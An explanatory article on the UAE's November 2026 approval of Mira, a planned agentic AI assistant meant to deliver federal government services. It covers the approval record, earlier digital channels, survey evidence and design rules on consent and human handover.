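# Mira and the UAE's plan for a single AI interface to all government services

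## What did the UAE approve in November 2026, and who approved it?

Mira is an artificial intelligence (AI) assistant through which the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to deliver all of its services. People will talk to it on a phone in ordinary words, and it is meant to find the right service and carry it out. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's Prime Minister, announced the plan's approval on 23 November 2026. The first services are due in March 2027, and officials aim to include all services by the end of that year. Mira's official English title is the UAE Government Concierge Agent. In Arabic it is the "personal government assistant", and newspapers spell its name both ميرة and ميره. As of early December 2026, the public cannot use Mira, and there is no record of how well it works.

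### A federal government and seven emirates

The UAE is a federation of seven emirates: Abu Dhabi, Dubai, Sharjah, Ajman, Umm Al Quwain, Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah. Each has its own ruler and administration. The federal head of state is the President, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who is also the Ruler of Abu Dhabi. The Prime Minister, Sheikh Mohammed, chairs the Cabinet, which directs the federal ministries and authorities. He is also Vice President and Ruler of Dubai, so he heads both the federal government and Dubai's. He spoke for the federal government in the November announcements.

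The constitution lists the subjects that belong to the federation and leaves the rest to the emirates. The federal list includes nationality, passports, residence, immigration, education and public health. Business licences, land registration, tenancy contracts and municipal permits are mostly emirate matters. The division is less clear in practice, because Dubai has its own directorate for residence permits, and both Dubai and Abu Dhabi regulate health care and private schools within their borders. A family that moves to Dubai will deal with federal bodies for some papers and with Dubai's for others. The larger emirates also have their own apps for their services, TAMM in Abu Dhabi and DubaiNow in Dubai.

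Because of this division, the phrase "all government services", which Sheikh Mohammed used on 23 November, could mean services from every public body or only those the federal government provides. The evidence better fits the narrower meaning. On 25 November the Cabinet told federal entities to connect their services to Mira, and the reports of that meeting mention no such order to the emirates. Most of Sheikh Mohammed's own examples also support the narrower meaning, though less firmly: a parent asking about a child's progress at a state school, a patient following up appointments, a pensioner checking a pension, and a citizen renewing a passport or identity card. His remaining example, an investor renewing contracts, could involve either federal or emirate services. He did not announce whether TAMM and DubaiNow will link to Mira or carry on separately.

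### What makes it an agent

The word "agent" in Mira's English title is a technical term for AI software that plans and carries out a series of steps using tools, such as access to records, forms and payment systems. If someone asked an agent to renew a passport, it could look up the person's file, work out which documents are missing, fill in the application, ask for confirmation and submit it. A chatbot is built on the same kind of model but only returns text, so it would list the documents and the fee, and the person would have to complete the application.

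The federal government already has an assistant on its web portal. The UAE Government's *U-Ask* describes it as an "AI-powered conversational assistant" that simplifies access to information and services. The same page mentions a login through UAE Pass, the national digital identity, and connections to other government systems, so on paper U-Ask can do somewhat more than answer questions. According to Sheikh Mohammed, Mira differs in that it carries out government transactions, rather than only answering queries about them, and coordinates with all the bodies concerned.

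The official language varies on how much an agent may decide for itself. In April 2026 the government set a target of moving half of its sectors and services to agentic AI within two years. In Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, Sheikh Mohammed gave the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The Arabic term for agentic AI translates literally as "assistive AI", and the Dubai radio station TAG 91.1 used that translation in *H.H. Sheikh Mohammed directs task force to 'accelerate work' on AI assistant*. The most detailed Arabic account of the November launch is closer to the Arabic term. It describes Mira as helping a person identify a service, review data, confirm the request and complete the transaction, according to each service's requirements. The November statements do not make clear whether Mira, or an agent behind it, will also have the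 very different power to rule on whether an applicant qualifies.

### From the October promise to the Cabinet meeting

Sheikh Mohammed first promised the change in early October, in a post on X welcoming a survey by the consultancy BCG. He wrote that the survey had ranked the UAE first in the world for satisfaction with digital government services, and that in November the government would hold a major event to announce the biggest change yet in the form of its services and how it delivers them. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026) carried the post on 7 October. Al Bayan's *اليوم إعلان أكبر تغيير بالخدمات الحكومية* (2026), the Dubai daily's preview on the morning of the event, dates the promise to 6 October. In the post, Sheikh Mohammed did not name a product, hint that the change would involve an assistant, or present the change as a remedy for poor service.

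The event took place on Monday 23 November at Expo City Dubai, in the Dubai Exhibition Centre according to a photo caption in The National's *The Mira app is an investment in time itself* (2026). That afternoon, Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد يعتمد الشكل الجديد لخدمات حكومة الإمارات* (2026) printed Sheikh Mohammed's post in full. He wrote, "We approved today" the new form of federal government services, in front of the government's 1,000 most important officials. He said it would be one interface for all government services, a personal assistant on the phone of every citizen, resident and visitor, and would start in March 2027.

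Much of the Cabinet attended the public event that the government had organised to present the new form of its services. Al Bayan's *محمد بن راشد* (2026), a long account from late that evening, lists four deputy prime ministers in the audience: Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed, Sheikh Saif bin Zayed and Sheikh Abdullah bin Zayed. Other ministers, senior officials and media figures also attended. The Cabinet did not meet in formal session until two days later.

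*UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services; available from March 2027* (Saseendran, 2026) reports that Mohamed bin Taliah, an assistant minister of Cabinet affairs, said from the stage that a priority group of services would come first and the rest would follow in phases. Several reports used the word "launch", which is a little misleading because the services will arrive in phases and none began on 23 November. Officials say that Mira will be available to everyone from March 2027, meaning that everyone may use it, but many services will still be missing.

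Sheikh Mohammed chaired the Cabinet meeting on Wednesday 25 November. Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), which reproduces a report by the state news agency WAM, quotes his summary. The Cabinet "reviewed the plan to roll out Mira", directed the formation of executive teams to speed up the work, and instructed all federal entities to connect their services within Cabinet-approved timelines. It also approved a government strategy for agentic AI and FedAI, the shared platform on which federal entities are to build and run their agents. At the same meeting, it passed several other measures that affect such systems, including a national cyber crisis framework, a "zero trust" security policy (under which no user or device gets access without a check) and a new section of the federal government's financial rules on buying AI.

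Ministries began preparing within the week. On 30 November, Al Bayan's *ورشة عمل لتسريع جاهزية الجهات الحكومية لـ«ميره»* (2026) reported a workshop for officials and service teams on getting government bodies ready for Mira.

### What kind of approval it was

The accounts disagree about who approved the service model, and in what form. On 23 November Sheikh Mohammed wrote "we approved". The Arabic verb, *i'tamada*, can mean to approve, to adopt or to endorse, and Emirati leaders use it for many kinds of decisions, including those about laws and logos. In a post about the same event, Sheikh Mansour wrote that the government had "announced" the assistant. Al Bayan's evening account said that Sheikh Mohammed "witnessed" the launch of the new form. None of these words identifies a legal instrument.

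Reports from 25 November disagree on whether the Cabinet approved Mira or only reviewed a plan to launch it. The Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad first reported a review of the launch plan, in *محمد بن راشد يترأس اجتماعاً لمجلس الوزراء ويطلع على خطة إطلاق المساعد* (2026). A few hours later it published *مجلس الوزراء برئاسة محمد بن راشد يعتمد «ميرة» المساعد الشخصي الحكومي* (2026), with a headline saying that the Cabinet had approved Mira as the "unified and exclusive" platform for the government's services. WAM's English headline also said the Cabinet had approved Mira, but Sheikh Mohammed's statement below it refers to a review. Al Bayan's report of the meeting, *محمد بن راشد* (2026), includes his line about approving the new service model before 1,000 officials as if he had said it there, although it comes from his post two days earlier. Anyone who read only that report would conclude that the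 Cabinet had adopted the model on the 25th.

WAM reported explicitly that the Cabinet approved both the agentic AI strategy and FedAI, and Sheikh Mohammed said the same. It is less clear who approved the service model, but most of the evidence suggests that Sheikh Mohammed adopted it as head of the government on 23 November, and that the Cabinet then treated it as settled and turned to carrying it out. The Cabinet may have formally approved Mira, since two headlines report that it did, but both may well be based on a single WAM release.

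A published decision would resolve this. Federal laws and Cabinet resolutions in the UAE normally carry a number and appear in the official gazette. As of early December 2026, no numbered resolution, decree or other official text setting out the single-interface model appears to be public. The record consists of Sheikh Mohammed's posts, the news agency's report and related press coverage.

The gap probably makes little difference inside the government. The Cabinet, chaired by the Prime Minister, has given federal entities an instruction with deadlines, and a ministry is unlikely to wait for a gazette notice before complying. The gap matters more for the public, as the word "exclusive" shows. If that word is in a Cabinet decision, the government's websites, separate apps and perhaps service counters may eventually close, and people who cannot or will not use the assistant will need another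 way to get services. If a headline writer added the word, Mira may simply join the existing channels. Sheikh Mohammed's phrase "one interface" suggests the first reading but doesn't confirm it.

### Who is responsible

Reports name two people as leading the work. One is Mohammad Abdullah Al Gergawi, the Minister of Cabinet Affairs, who introduced Mira at the event and attended the workshop a week later. Al Bayan also calls him chairman of the national committee for agentic AI. Saseendran reports that he chairs both the taskforce carrying out the agentic AI programme and the project's executive committee. These may be different names for overlapping bodies. Al Gergawi also said that more than 1,000 people were working to make the UAE's government services the best in the world, a separate figure from the 1,000 officials in the audience.

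Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a Vice President and deputy prime minister, oversees the programme and chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development. The council was previously called the Ministerial Development Council, and Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council to AI and Development Council* presents the change as part of the same move towards agentic AI. Political responsibility is fairly clear, since Sheikh Mohammed announced the model, Sheikh Mansour supervises the programme and Al Gergawi runs it.

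The announcement did not name an operator for Mira, so it is unclear who will run it from day to day, answer for its mistakes and settle disputes between ministries over requests that involve several of them. The government has also approved a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*, will bring public data, AI and digital government capabilities into one national system. That remit would make it an obvious candidate to operate Mira, but this is an inference.

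In his posts of 23 and 25 November, Sheikh Mohammed did not give a budget or name the companies that will build Mira or the AI model it will use. He mentioned the Cabinet's timelines but not the dates by which each ministry must connect. He promised that people could speak to the government in their own language but did not list the languages, which could number in the dozens because most residents are foreigners. He also described no way for a person to challenge something Mira has done. He included visitors among the intended users, while Al Gergawi, as Saseendran reported him, spoke of citizens and residents. Visitors have no Emirati identity card and much thinner government records, so an assistant that works from those records would have far less information about them.

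## How did people reach government services before, and what was wrong with that?

Mira follows about 25 years of work to make the Emirati government easier to reach. In that time people moved from service counters to a web portal, then to phone apps with a shared login, and most recently to a chatbot that answers questions about services. Each step saved people some trouble, but they still had to do much of the organising themselves when a need involved more than one public body.

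### Counters and the first web services

The federal government began offering services in the 1970s, soon after the emirates formed the federation. For most of the next three decades, people took their papers to the relevant office, waited, and came back for the result. If a second body had to approve something, they took the papers there too. Saseendran reports that when Al Gergawi introduced Mira, he recalled how Sheikh Mohammed visited service centres in this period to see what stood between customers and employees, and at one stage ordered staff to remove the doors between them.

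One of the first electronic services was eDirham, a system for paying government fees, which the UAE Government's *Press kit* dates to 2001. In June 2004 the Ministry of Finance began a plan for electronic government infrastructure, and in 2010 the Prime Minister's Office drew up a strategy to improve services. After 2011 the work passed to the telecommunications regulator, now called the Telecommunications and Digital Government Regulatory Authority (TDRA).

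Sheikh Mohammed launched the federal web portal in 2011, according to the UAE Government's *Press kit*. It was first called Government.ae and is now U.ae. A portal like this is mainly a directory that explains each service and links to the government body that provides it. People could learn the requirements without a trip to an office, but they still had to apply to each body separately.

### The move to phones

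On 22 May 2013 Sheikh Mohammed gave the federal government two years to put its services on mobile phones. The UAE Government's *UAE mGovernment initiative* describes his aim as moving customer service centres into every customer's device, so that people could use them at any hour. On the second anniversary he announced that 337 priority services from 41 federal entities were available on phones. By the government's measure, 32 of the entities had finished the move and the other nine had completed at least 90 per cent of it. These figures cover only priority services and don't show how many people used them.

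The government also opened an app store for its own apps, which it describes as the first government app store in the world. People could find the apps in one place, but they still had to choose the right one, install it and learn how to use it.

The same programme also included less visible systems that connect public bodies to each other. A network called FedNet links the computer systems of federal entities, and the Government Service Bus lets federal and local bodies exchange data. Ministries have therefore had the technical means to pass records to each other for about a decade. These systems allow ministries to stop asking people for papers the state already holds, but do not require them to redesign their forms.

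When the UAE Government added phone services in 2013, it kept its web services and service centres. It describes mobile government as something that "complements and enhances" the existing systems. This precedent is useful in judging whether Mira will be the only channel.

### One login for many services

People often needed separate usernames and passwords for different services. To address this, the government introduced SmartPass, which it later upgraded to UAE Pass. With UAE Pass, people can use one identity to sign in to federal and local services and to sign documents.

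UAE Pass has more than 11 million users and handles 1.5 million digital transactions a day, or about 550 million a year at that rate, according to Alzaabi (2025) in *UAE PASS evolving toward a smarter, people-first future*. Connector's *UAE Maintains Lead In Global Digital Transformation*, which carries a state news agency text, gives a much lower figure of 173 million digital transactions for the UAE Government in 2024. The UAE Pass figure probably includes other uses, such as logins and services outside the federal government, so it is not a good measure of how many federal services people complete.

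UAE Pass let people prove their identity, but it did not help them find the right service or reduce the number of applications they had to make.

### U.ae today

The UAE Government's *U.ae User Guide* shows how the portal works in 2026. A person opens the services page and types a keyword, or filters the list by category, by federal or local level, or by entity. They then choose a service and press "Start Service". The portal may send them to the responsible entity's website, where they sign in with UAE Pass and follow its steps.

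People can use the keyword search to find a service without knowing which entity provides it, but they have to know that the service exists and roughly what it is called. If that service leads to a second one, they have to search again.

### U-Ask

The government added U-Ask, an AI chatbot, to the portal in May 2023. It developed the chatbot with Microsoft and the consultancy PwC Middle East, according to Khaleej Times. At launch, users could ask about a service's requirements in Arabic or English and receive a direct link to apply (Bhat, 2023, *UAE launches AI-powered chatbot 'U-Ask' for streamlined government services*).

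TDRA described the project in a 2023 case study for the *ENACT Project*, a collection of examples that ESCWA, the United Nations commission for Western Asia, gathered from Arab governments. The assistant used ChatGPT, and the portal had more than 10,000 pages in two languages. TDRA found it hard to add the new features to such a large site and to handle so much information within data protection rules. Users' questions also revealed more than 200 gaps in the portal's content, which the team then addressed. Any assistant will face this problem, because its answers depend on the material that ministries supply. Zawya reported that TDRA later extended the generative AI to other government portals.

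In broad terms, U-Ask in 2026 uses a language model to interpret a question asked in ordinary words, answer it and direct the person to the relevant service. According to the UAE Government, it works in Arabic and English and can translate its answers into more than 30 languages. People can use text, voice or video, a choice the government presents as especially useful for older people and people with disabilities. U-Ask connects to other government systems through APIs, which are defined ways for one computer system to request data or an action from another. These connections and the UAE Pass login are meant to let government bodies tailor information and services to each person.

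U-Ask most likely informs people and links them to services, while the application itself takes place on the responsible entity's own system. The government's page on U-Ask says it helps people "complete government transactions more easily", which could mean that it submits applications itself. But the same page describes users "getting guided to relevant services", and the U.ae guide presents U-Ask as a tool for finding information. According to TDRA's case study, U-Ask supplied information, while people reached about 3,000 transactional services through UAE Pass. None of these documents names a transaction that U-Ask completes by itself.

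There is little good evidence of U-Ask's effect. TDRA counted 2 million visits to U.ae in May and June 2023, 11 per cent more than a year earlier, and reported that 89 per cent of the public were happy with the new version. Those figures cover the whole portal in the new version's first weeks. The government also estimates that people made 11 million fewer visits to service centres, but it credits digital initiatives "such as U-Ask", so the estimate does not separate out the chatbot's contribution.

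### Single apps in Abu Dhabi and Dubai

Abu Dhabi and Dubai had each already brought many of their services into one app. People use these apps, TAMM in Abu Dhabi and DubaiNow in Dubai, to pay bills and renew vehicle registrations, among other things. TAMM offers more than 1,200 services and DubaiNow offers 380, according to a photo caption published with Bin Bishr's *Mira is a milestone* (2026). These counts are not a reliable way to compare the emirates, because one government may count three services where another counts one.

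TAMM also has an AI agent, AutoGov, that already does some of what officials promise for Mira. Carrasco, Littig and colleagues (2026), in the BCG report *Citizens Are Open to Public AI Services. Governments Must Seize the Opportunity*, describe it as managing recurring tasks such as renewing licences, paying utility bills and booking routine health appointments. Residents do not have to start each transaction, but AutoGov notifies them at each step, and they can change the settings or override it at any point.

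One emirate already uses an AI agent, AutoGov, which makes the federal plan seem more feasible. But AutoGov's tasks are easier than many of those planned for Mira. A licence renewal falls on a known date and usually follows the same steps, while a new need, such as moving a family to the country, involves several government bodies and differs from case to case. BCG describes what AutoGov does but not how often it makes mistakes.

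Each app reduced the number of places people have to look within its emirate, but neither could do so for the whole country. Someone who moves from Abu Dhabi to Dubai has to switch apps.

### How fragmented the system was

The number of federal apps and websites is hard to establish, so the available counts give only a rough picture of the fragmentation. The phone programme covered 41 federal entities in 2015. If each had one website and one app, people would have had more than 80 places to look, though some entities may have shared an app and others may have had several. TDRA's figure of about 3,000 transactional services in 2023 includes services from "all entities", so it cannot be used as a federal total. It may also overlap with the counts for TAMM and DubaiNow.

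Earlier reforms mostly focused on the procedures themselves. In late 2023 the government began the Zero Government Bureaucracy programme, which aimed to cancel at least 2,000 procedures and halve the time procedures take. A count of cancelled procedures doesn't show how many apps or websites people stopped needing, and it is unclear how many apps or websites the earlier programmes closed. The merging of services for Mira is part of the 2026 programme.

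The number of places matters less than the connections between them. For example, a foreign couple in Dubai who have a baby need a birth certificate from the health authorities, a passport from their own country, a residence permit from Dubai's directorate and an identity card from a federal authority. Most of these steps require a document from an earlier one. Even if each body has a fast and pleasant website, the parents still have to work out the order, copy details from one site to the next and notice if something has stalled.

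### The survey that put the UAE first

People in the UAE nevertheless rate their digital services highly. The survey that Sheikh Mohammed cited in October is BCG's Digital Government Citizen Survey, which has run every two years since 2012. The 2026 edition had 48,500 respondents in 44 countries (BCG, 2026), an average of about 1,100 per country. Carrasco and colleagues describe it as an online survey that randomly sampled people who call themselves regular internet users. BCG balanced the sample by traits such as location and gender, and gives a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points.

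In a BCG survey, 89 per cent of UAE respondents rated digital government services highly, the largest share of any country surveyed. Emarat Al Youm's *تقرير لـBCG* (2026) reported this on 6 October from the Gulf edition of the results. It also reported that 76 per cent considered their latest online government transaction better than their usual dealings with private companies. Al Bayan printed Sheikh Mohammed's broader version of this finding, that more than 75 per cent believed the government's services surpassed the private sector's digital services. Respondents could have preferred their latest government transaction without holding that general view.

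The UAE also came first for use of digital services, at 53 per cent, compared with 38 per cent globally. BCG's *デジタル行政サービスの満足度は世界平均 66％と 10 年前と比較し低下、 AI 活用がサービス改善の追い風に* (2026), a Japanese press release about the same survey, explains the calculation. BCG takes 30 online services, such as passport renewal and school enrolment, finds the share of respondents who used each one at least once in the past two years, and averages the 30 shares. The share of people who used at least one service could therefore be higher than 53 per cent.

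The October figures do not quite match the main report from July. In a chart of leading countries, Carrasco and colleagues give 84 per cent as the highest score for overall satisfaction, below the 89 per cent later reported for the UAE. The most likely explanation is that BCG subtracted dissatisfied respondents from one figure but not the other, since its headline satisfaction figures are net scores. The highest score for use in the July chart is 54 per cent, one point above the UAE's October figure. The UAE's figure may have been revised slightly, or another country may have led. The UAE is in the top ten on all four measures in the chart, so its exact rank matters little, but these discrepancies make any claim that it narrowly ranked first less certain.

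A more important limit is that an online survey of regular internet users leaves out many of the people who find digital services hardest, including some older residents and workers with little education. The sample does appear to include foreign residents, because BCG has used "citizens" in its Gulf reports for both nationals and international residents. BCG also sells advice on digital government and AI, and in its report it urges governments to move faster on AI, so it has an interest in the conclusion, though no obvious reason to favour the UAE over other countries.

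Other surveys and rankings also rated the UAE's services highly. In an earlier BCG study, the UAE had a net satisfaction score of 73 per cent, against an average of 64 per cent in developed countries (Ahmad, 2021). In November 2026 the country rose six places to fifth in the United Nations' E-Government Development Index (Emirates 24|7, *UAE rises to fifth globally in E-Government Development Index*, 2026). Al Bayan reported that week that Dubai came first among cities in the UN's index of local online services. The UN indices measure what governments provide, while the BCG survey measures what people think of it.

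### Why replace something people like?

A government with these scores could reasonably have kept its existing model. The survey cannot have prompted the change, since the government set its 50 per cent target for agentic AI in April, before BCG published any results. In October officials presented the scores as a reason to continue. Al Bayan quoted the view that global leadership in satisfaction obliges the government to keep renewing its services. It also carried a statement from Al Gergawi, who said the aim was to move from digital services to smarter and faster ones that anticipate what people need.

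BCG's results give some support to the idea that high satisfaction does not last by itself. In the countries that took part in both 2016 and 2026, use of online government services rose by 15 percentage points, but net satisfaction fell from 79 to 66 per cent, and the share of people who reported no problems fell from 40 to 35 per cent. Carrasco and colleagues attribute the declines to services becoming more complicated, with more parts that could fail, and to people coming to expect the quality they get from the best private companies. They also advise governments against laying AI over a service that does not work properly, a warning that applies to the UAE. An assistant could hide a confusing process from the user until something goes wrong.

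When officials presented Mira, Bin Taliah said that people would no longer have to remember which government entity provides a service or understand each entity's requirements, according to Saseendran. On this account, the problem with the older model is that it follows the structure of the government. People with a new baby or an expired passport have to work out which ministries they need before they can begin.

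The way U.ae works supports part of this diagnosis, since the portal still lets users sort services by entity and may send them to an entity's own site to apply. But keyword search and U-Ask already help a person who needs one service and does not know who provides it. The case for Mira is stronger for needs that involve several entities, because none of the earlier federal channels took over the work of putting the steps in order and passing documents between those entities.

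This also helps explain how people can be satisfied with a system that gives them unnecessary work. BCG's question about the latest transaction covers a service the person has already found and used, so it doesn't measure the time they spent looking for it or the services they never discovered. Bin Taliah's reported remarks don't include a figure for how often people go to the wrong entity or give up, so the size of the problem is unknown. If most people need only one service at a time, Mira may improve things less than officials expect. Satisfaction scores are also already high, which leaves little room for a visible rise.

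People in the UAE seem willing to try an AI assistant. Emarat Al Youm reported that 82 per cent of the survey's UAE respondents use AI every week. Fifty-three per cent thought the benefits of AI in government outweigh the risks, compared with 36 per cent worldwide.

The table compares how the models divide the work. The last row describes what officials have announced for Mira.

| Model | Who finds the service? | Who gathers the documents? | Who coordinates the entities? |
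|---|---|---|---|
| Web portal (U.ae) | The person, by searching or filtering a list | The person | The person |
| Phone app | The person, by choosing an app and a service within it | Usually the person | Usually the person |
| Chatbot (U-Ask) | The chatbot suggests a service and links to it | The person, with the chatbot's guidance | The person |
| Single-interface model (Mira) | The assistant, from a need the person describes | The assistant, using records that entities hold | The assistant and the entities |

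## What is Mira meant to do with a request?

Officials want people to tell Mira what they need and leave the rest to the government. Bin Taliah explained the idea at a workshop for federal entities in August 2026, before the public had heard of Mira. Al Bayan reported him saying that people want a result, not a series of procedures, and that the real change is moving the burden of carrying out a service from the customer to the government. He would therefore judge an assistant by whether it completes the service, however many messages it exchanges.

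### The announced functions

Taken together, the statements of 23 November give Mira these functions:

- interpret a request that a person makes in their own words;
- identify the service that meets it;
- recognise the person and use information that government entities already hold about them;
- prepare the documents that the service requires;
- help the person check the data and confirm the request;
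- carry out the transaction and coordinate the entities involved;
- answer questions and supply the person's official documents, at any hour.

Some of these are less precise than they look. In the Arabic post that Al Bayan printed, Sheikh Mohammed wrote that people could speak to Mira in their "simple language", which most likely means everyday speech instead of official terms. Saseendran reported a larger promise, that Mira would let people use the language they prefer. Software that works well in informal Arabic may still work poorly in Malayalam or Tagalog. Mistakes also matter more when Mira fills in a form than when it answers a question, because a misspelled name could end up on an official document.

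Mira is meant to do two things with documents. Bin Taliah said it would prepare and present the papers a customer needs for an application, such as a certificate from another entity. Sheikh Mohammed wrote that it would give people their own government documents, so someone might also use it just to get a copy of a record.

Sheikh Mohammed's five examples also vary in difficulty. The parent asking about a child's progress and the pensioner asking about a pension only want information, although Mira has to identify them and have access to their records. The patient wants to track appointments and speak to a doctor by phone, so Mira would connect the two. Only the investor renewing contracts and the citizen renewing a passport or identity card need Mira to complete a transaction. Early success with the simpler requests would therefore be little evidence of how well Mira handles transactions.

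### When the services are due

The first group, due from March 2027, will include services related to residency, identity documents, passport renewals, education and health care, according to Saseendran. Passport renewal is the only specific service listed. "Education" could mean enrolling a child, seeing a school report or having a foreign degree recognised, and officials have not said which. The November announcements did not include dates for the groups that will follow during the year, or the number of services in any group.

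The timetable leaves about four months between the announcement and the first services, and about nine more for everything else. The earlier move to phones took two years for the priority services alone, and even then some entities had not quite finished. The comparison is not exact, because most services are already digital this time and entities have been preparing for agentic AI since the spring, but it suggests that the end of 2027 is an ambitious date.

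Mira's deadline also appears to conflict with the 50 per cent target. Mira is due to offer all government services by the end of 2027, but the target is for only half of them to move to agentic AI by 2028. The most likely explanation is that Mira can offer a service without an agent running it. Mira might collect a person's details and submit an ordinary application, which employees would then process as they do now. Applying would be easier, but the decision might take just as long.

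New agentic services also have to pass a check at a laboratory the government set up in October, where entities test them with members of the public. According to Al Bayan, the laboratory evaluates each service, helps the entity fix problems that users find, and confirms that the service is ready before it launches or expands. If the laboratory is strict, some services may miss their dates. Al Bayan's report does not give the standard a service has to meet or any test results.

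### The guide for government entities

The best evidence of how Mira should treat people is a practical guide to designing services with agentic AI, which the National Committee for Agentic AI released at the August workshop. The guide is only in Arabic, but the UAE Government (2026) summarises it in English on U.ae. The committee wrote it for agentic services in general, and Al Bayan's August report does not mention Mira, so applying the guide to Mira is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because Bin Taliah leads the government services part of the agentic AI project and presented both the guide and Mira's rollout.

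Under the guide, an entity should explain the steps to the person and get their agreement before taking any action. Al Bayan lists this principle after two others: understanding what the person means, and using data the government already has so that nobody has to resubmit information or documents they have given to any government body. If entities follow that order, Mira would look up someone's records before asking for consent. That may be unavoidable, since Mira can't explain the steps for renewing a passport until it has checked the person's file. But consent would then be required before submitting and paying, and perhaps not before looking up records.

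The consent principle also affects proactive services, which the government starts from data it holds before a person applies. At the launch, Al Gergawi spoke of a government that anticipates people's needs, Al Bayan reported. Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) describes Abu Dhabi's AutoGov as already paying what a person owes "without being asked". Under a strict reading of the federal guide, Mira could detect that a passport was about to expire and offer to renew it, but it would need the person's consent before applying or charging a fee. Officials could allow something closer to AutoGov by letting people give permission once for all future renewals. It is unclear from published accounts of the guide whether that would count as consent.

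The limits on what an agent may do are vaguer. The UAE Government writes that the assistant can complete "permitted actions" and carry out "authorised" ones, but doesn't explain who gives permission. It could come from the person, who agrees to a particular step, or from the government entity, which decides in advance what the software may do in its systems. A sound design would need both, because a person can agree to pay a fee but can't authorise Mira to approve their own application.

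The rules for handing a case to a person are clearer. When a case is unusual or a system fails, the guide calls for a transfer to a specialist employee, who receives the full details of the request and the steps already completed, so the customer should not have to explain everything again. This would address a common complaint about chatbots, but it depends on having enough staff. Sheikh Mohammed promised services 24 hours a day, and neither account of the guide gives the hours when employees will be available. It is also unclear whether people can ask for an employee at any time or only when the software cannot continue.

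The guide also covers a single secure way to pay, progress updates and a clear final result, which the person can question, correct or object to. The November announcements did not mention any way to challenge Mira, so the guide adds one, at least in principle. The guide sets standards for entities, but it is unclear how binding they are, because the published accounts don't describe a penalty for ignoring them. The laboratory could enforce the guide by refusing to approve services that fall short, but Al Bayan's report on the laboratory does not say that it tests services against the guide.

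### Renewing a passport

Passport renewal is a good first test because it is common and mostly involves one federal body, the authority for identity and citizenship. Only Emirati citizens hold UAE passports, so the government already has extensive records on every applicant. The table shows how a renewal might work. "Announced" includes what the guide expects of all agentic services, and "inferred" means the step follows from systems the government already uses.

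| Step | What would probably happen | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The citizen says that they need a new passport, and Mira identifies the service. | Announced |
| Identity check | The citizen logs in with UAE Pass. | Officials announced that Mira will know who the person is. The use of UAE Pass is inferred from U-Ask. |
| Retrieval of records | Mira gets the citizen's details and old passport number from the authority's system. | The use of existing records is announced. The technical connection, probably an API, is inferred. |
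| Eligibility check | Software or an employee checks that the citizen can have a new passport. | Unknown |
| Confirmation | Mira shows the details and the steps, and the citizen agrees. | Announced |
| Payment | The citizen pays the fee without leaving Mira. | A unified payment process is announced. How people will pay is unknown. |
| Issue | The authority approves the application and prints the passport. | Inferred. Whether an employee has to approve each renewal is unknown. |
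| Delivery | A courier brings the passport, or the citizen collects it. | Updates on progress are announced. The delivery method is unknown. |

The early steps have the firmest basis. U-Ask already uses UAE Pass and APIs, so it would be odd to build a second login for Mira. The government has also prepared the rules for reusing records. The UAE Government's *Digital Customer and Digital Government Service Policy* (2021) has an article on asking people for data only once, and the Cabinet has since approved a policy that, according to Dubai Media Office, makes digital records the official source of core data. This saves people from bringing papers, but it makes mistakes in the records more serious. If the file has the wrong date of birth, Mira will copy it into the application, and the confirmation step may be the citizen's only chance to notice.

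The eligibility check is the most important unknown. For most adults it should be simple, since software could confirm in seconds that the person is a citizen, the old passport is close to expiry, and nothing in the file prevents a renewal. Other cases need more care, such as a lost passport, a name that differs between two records, or a child whose parents disagree about the application. Under the guide, such cases would go to an employee, provided the software recognises them. Someone wrongly refused a renewal would probably complain, but a wrong approval might go unnoticed for years.

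Mira also can't complete a passport renewal through conversation alone. The authority has to print and deliver the booklet, and it may need a newer photograph than the one on file. For a straightforward renewal, Mira would save the citizen the work of finding the service and filling in the form, but the wait for the passport would depend mostly on the authority.

### Bringing a spouse to Dubai

Sponsoring a family member is much harder. Suppose a foreign engineer who lives in Dubai wants her husband to join her. She typically has to show that they are married, that she earns enough and that she has suitable housing. He needs permission to enter the country, a medical test, health insurance, a residence permit and an identity card.

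The evidence for all this is spread across several organisations. Her employment contract may be with a federal ministry, while Dubai keeps the register of tenancy contracts. Another country issued the marriage certificate, and the UAE's foreign ministry usually has to authenticate it. A private company provides the insurance. Dubai's directorate handles the residence permit, but a federal authority issues the identity card. The husband must also attend the medical test in person, and some steps cannot start until others finish.

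Mira could still help a great deal by working out the order of the steps, collecting the records that UAE bodies hold, and telling the engineer what only she can provide. Sayed Bakhit, a professor of media at Zayed University, told Al Bayan that Mira would show its real value in transactions like this one, which involve several entities and which it could turn into a single request. He suggested judging it by the time it saves, the steps it removes and the share of transactions that succeed at the first attempt. That success rate would be especially useful here, because one missing paper can hold up every later step.

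But the case raises problems that a passport renewal does not. The husband is abroad and probably has no UAE Pass, so it is unclear how he would prove his identity or agree to the use of his data. The guide's principle on consent refers to the customer, but this case involves two people. If he fails the medical test after his wife has paid several fees, someone has to decide which steps to cancel and what to refund. An employee who works for only one of the entities might not have the authority to make that decision.

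Predictions of very fast results are more plausible for renewals than for first applications. Gulf News' *Agentic AI is coming to UAE government services* suggests that visa renewals could take minutes instead of days, with the system sending each request to the right entity automatically. The government already holds most of the documents for a renewal, but a first application can require a certificate from abroad, and the government can shorten only its own checks, not the time it takes to get that certificate. Residency is in the March group, but if that covers only renewals, families will have to wait longer for help with first applications, which they probably find hardest.

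### Does "all services" include the emirates?

The engineer's case depends on whether Mira can reach Dubai's systems as well as federal ones. The Cabinet's order to federal entities suggests it may not, as does the government's usual terminology. The 2021 digital services policy defines "services" as those that federal entities provide. If officials used the word that way in November, "all government services" means all federal services.

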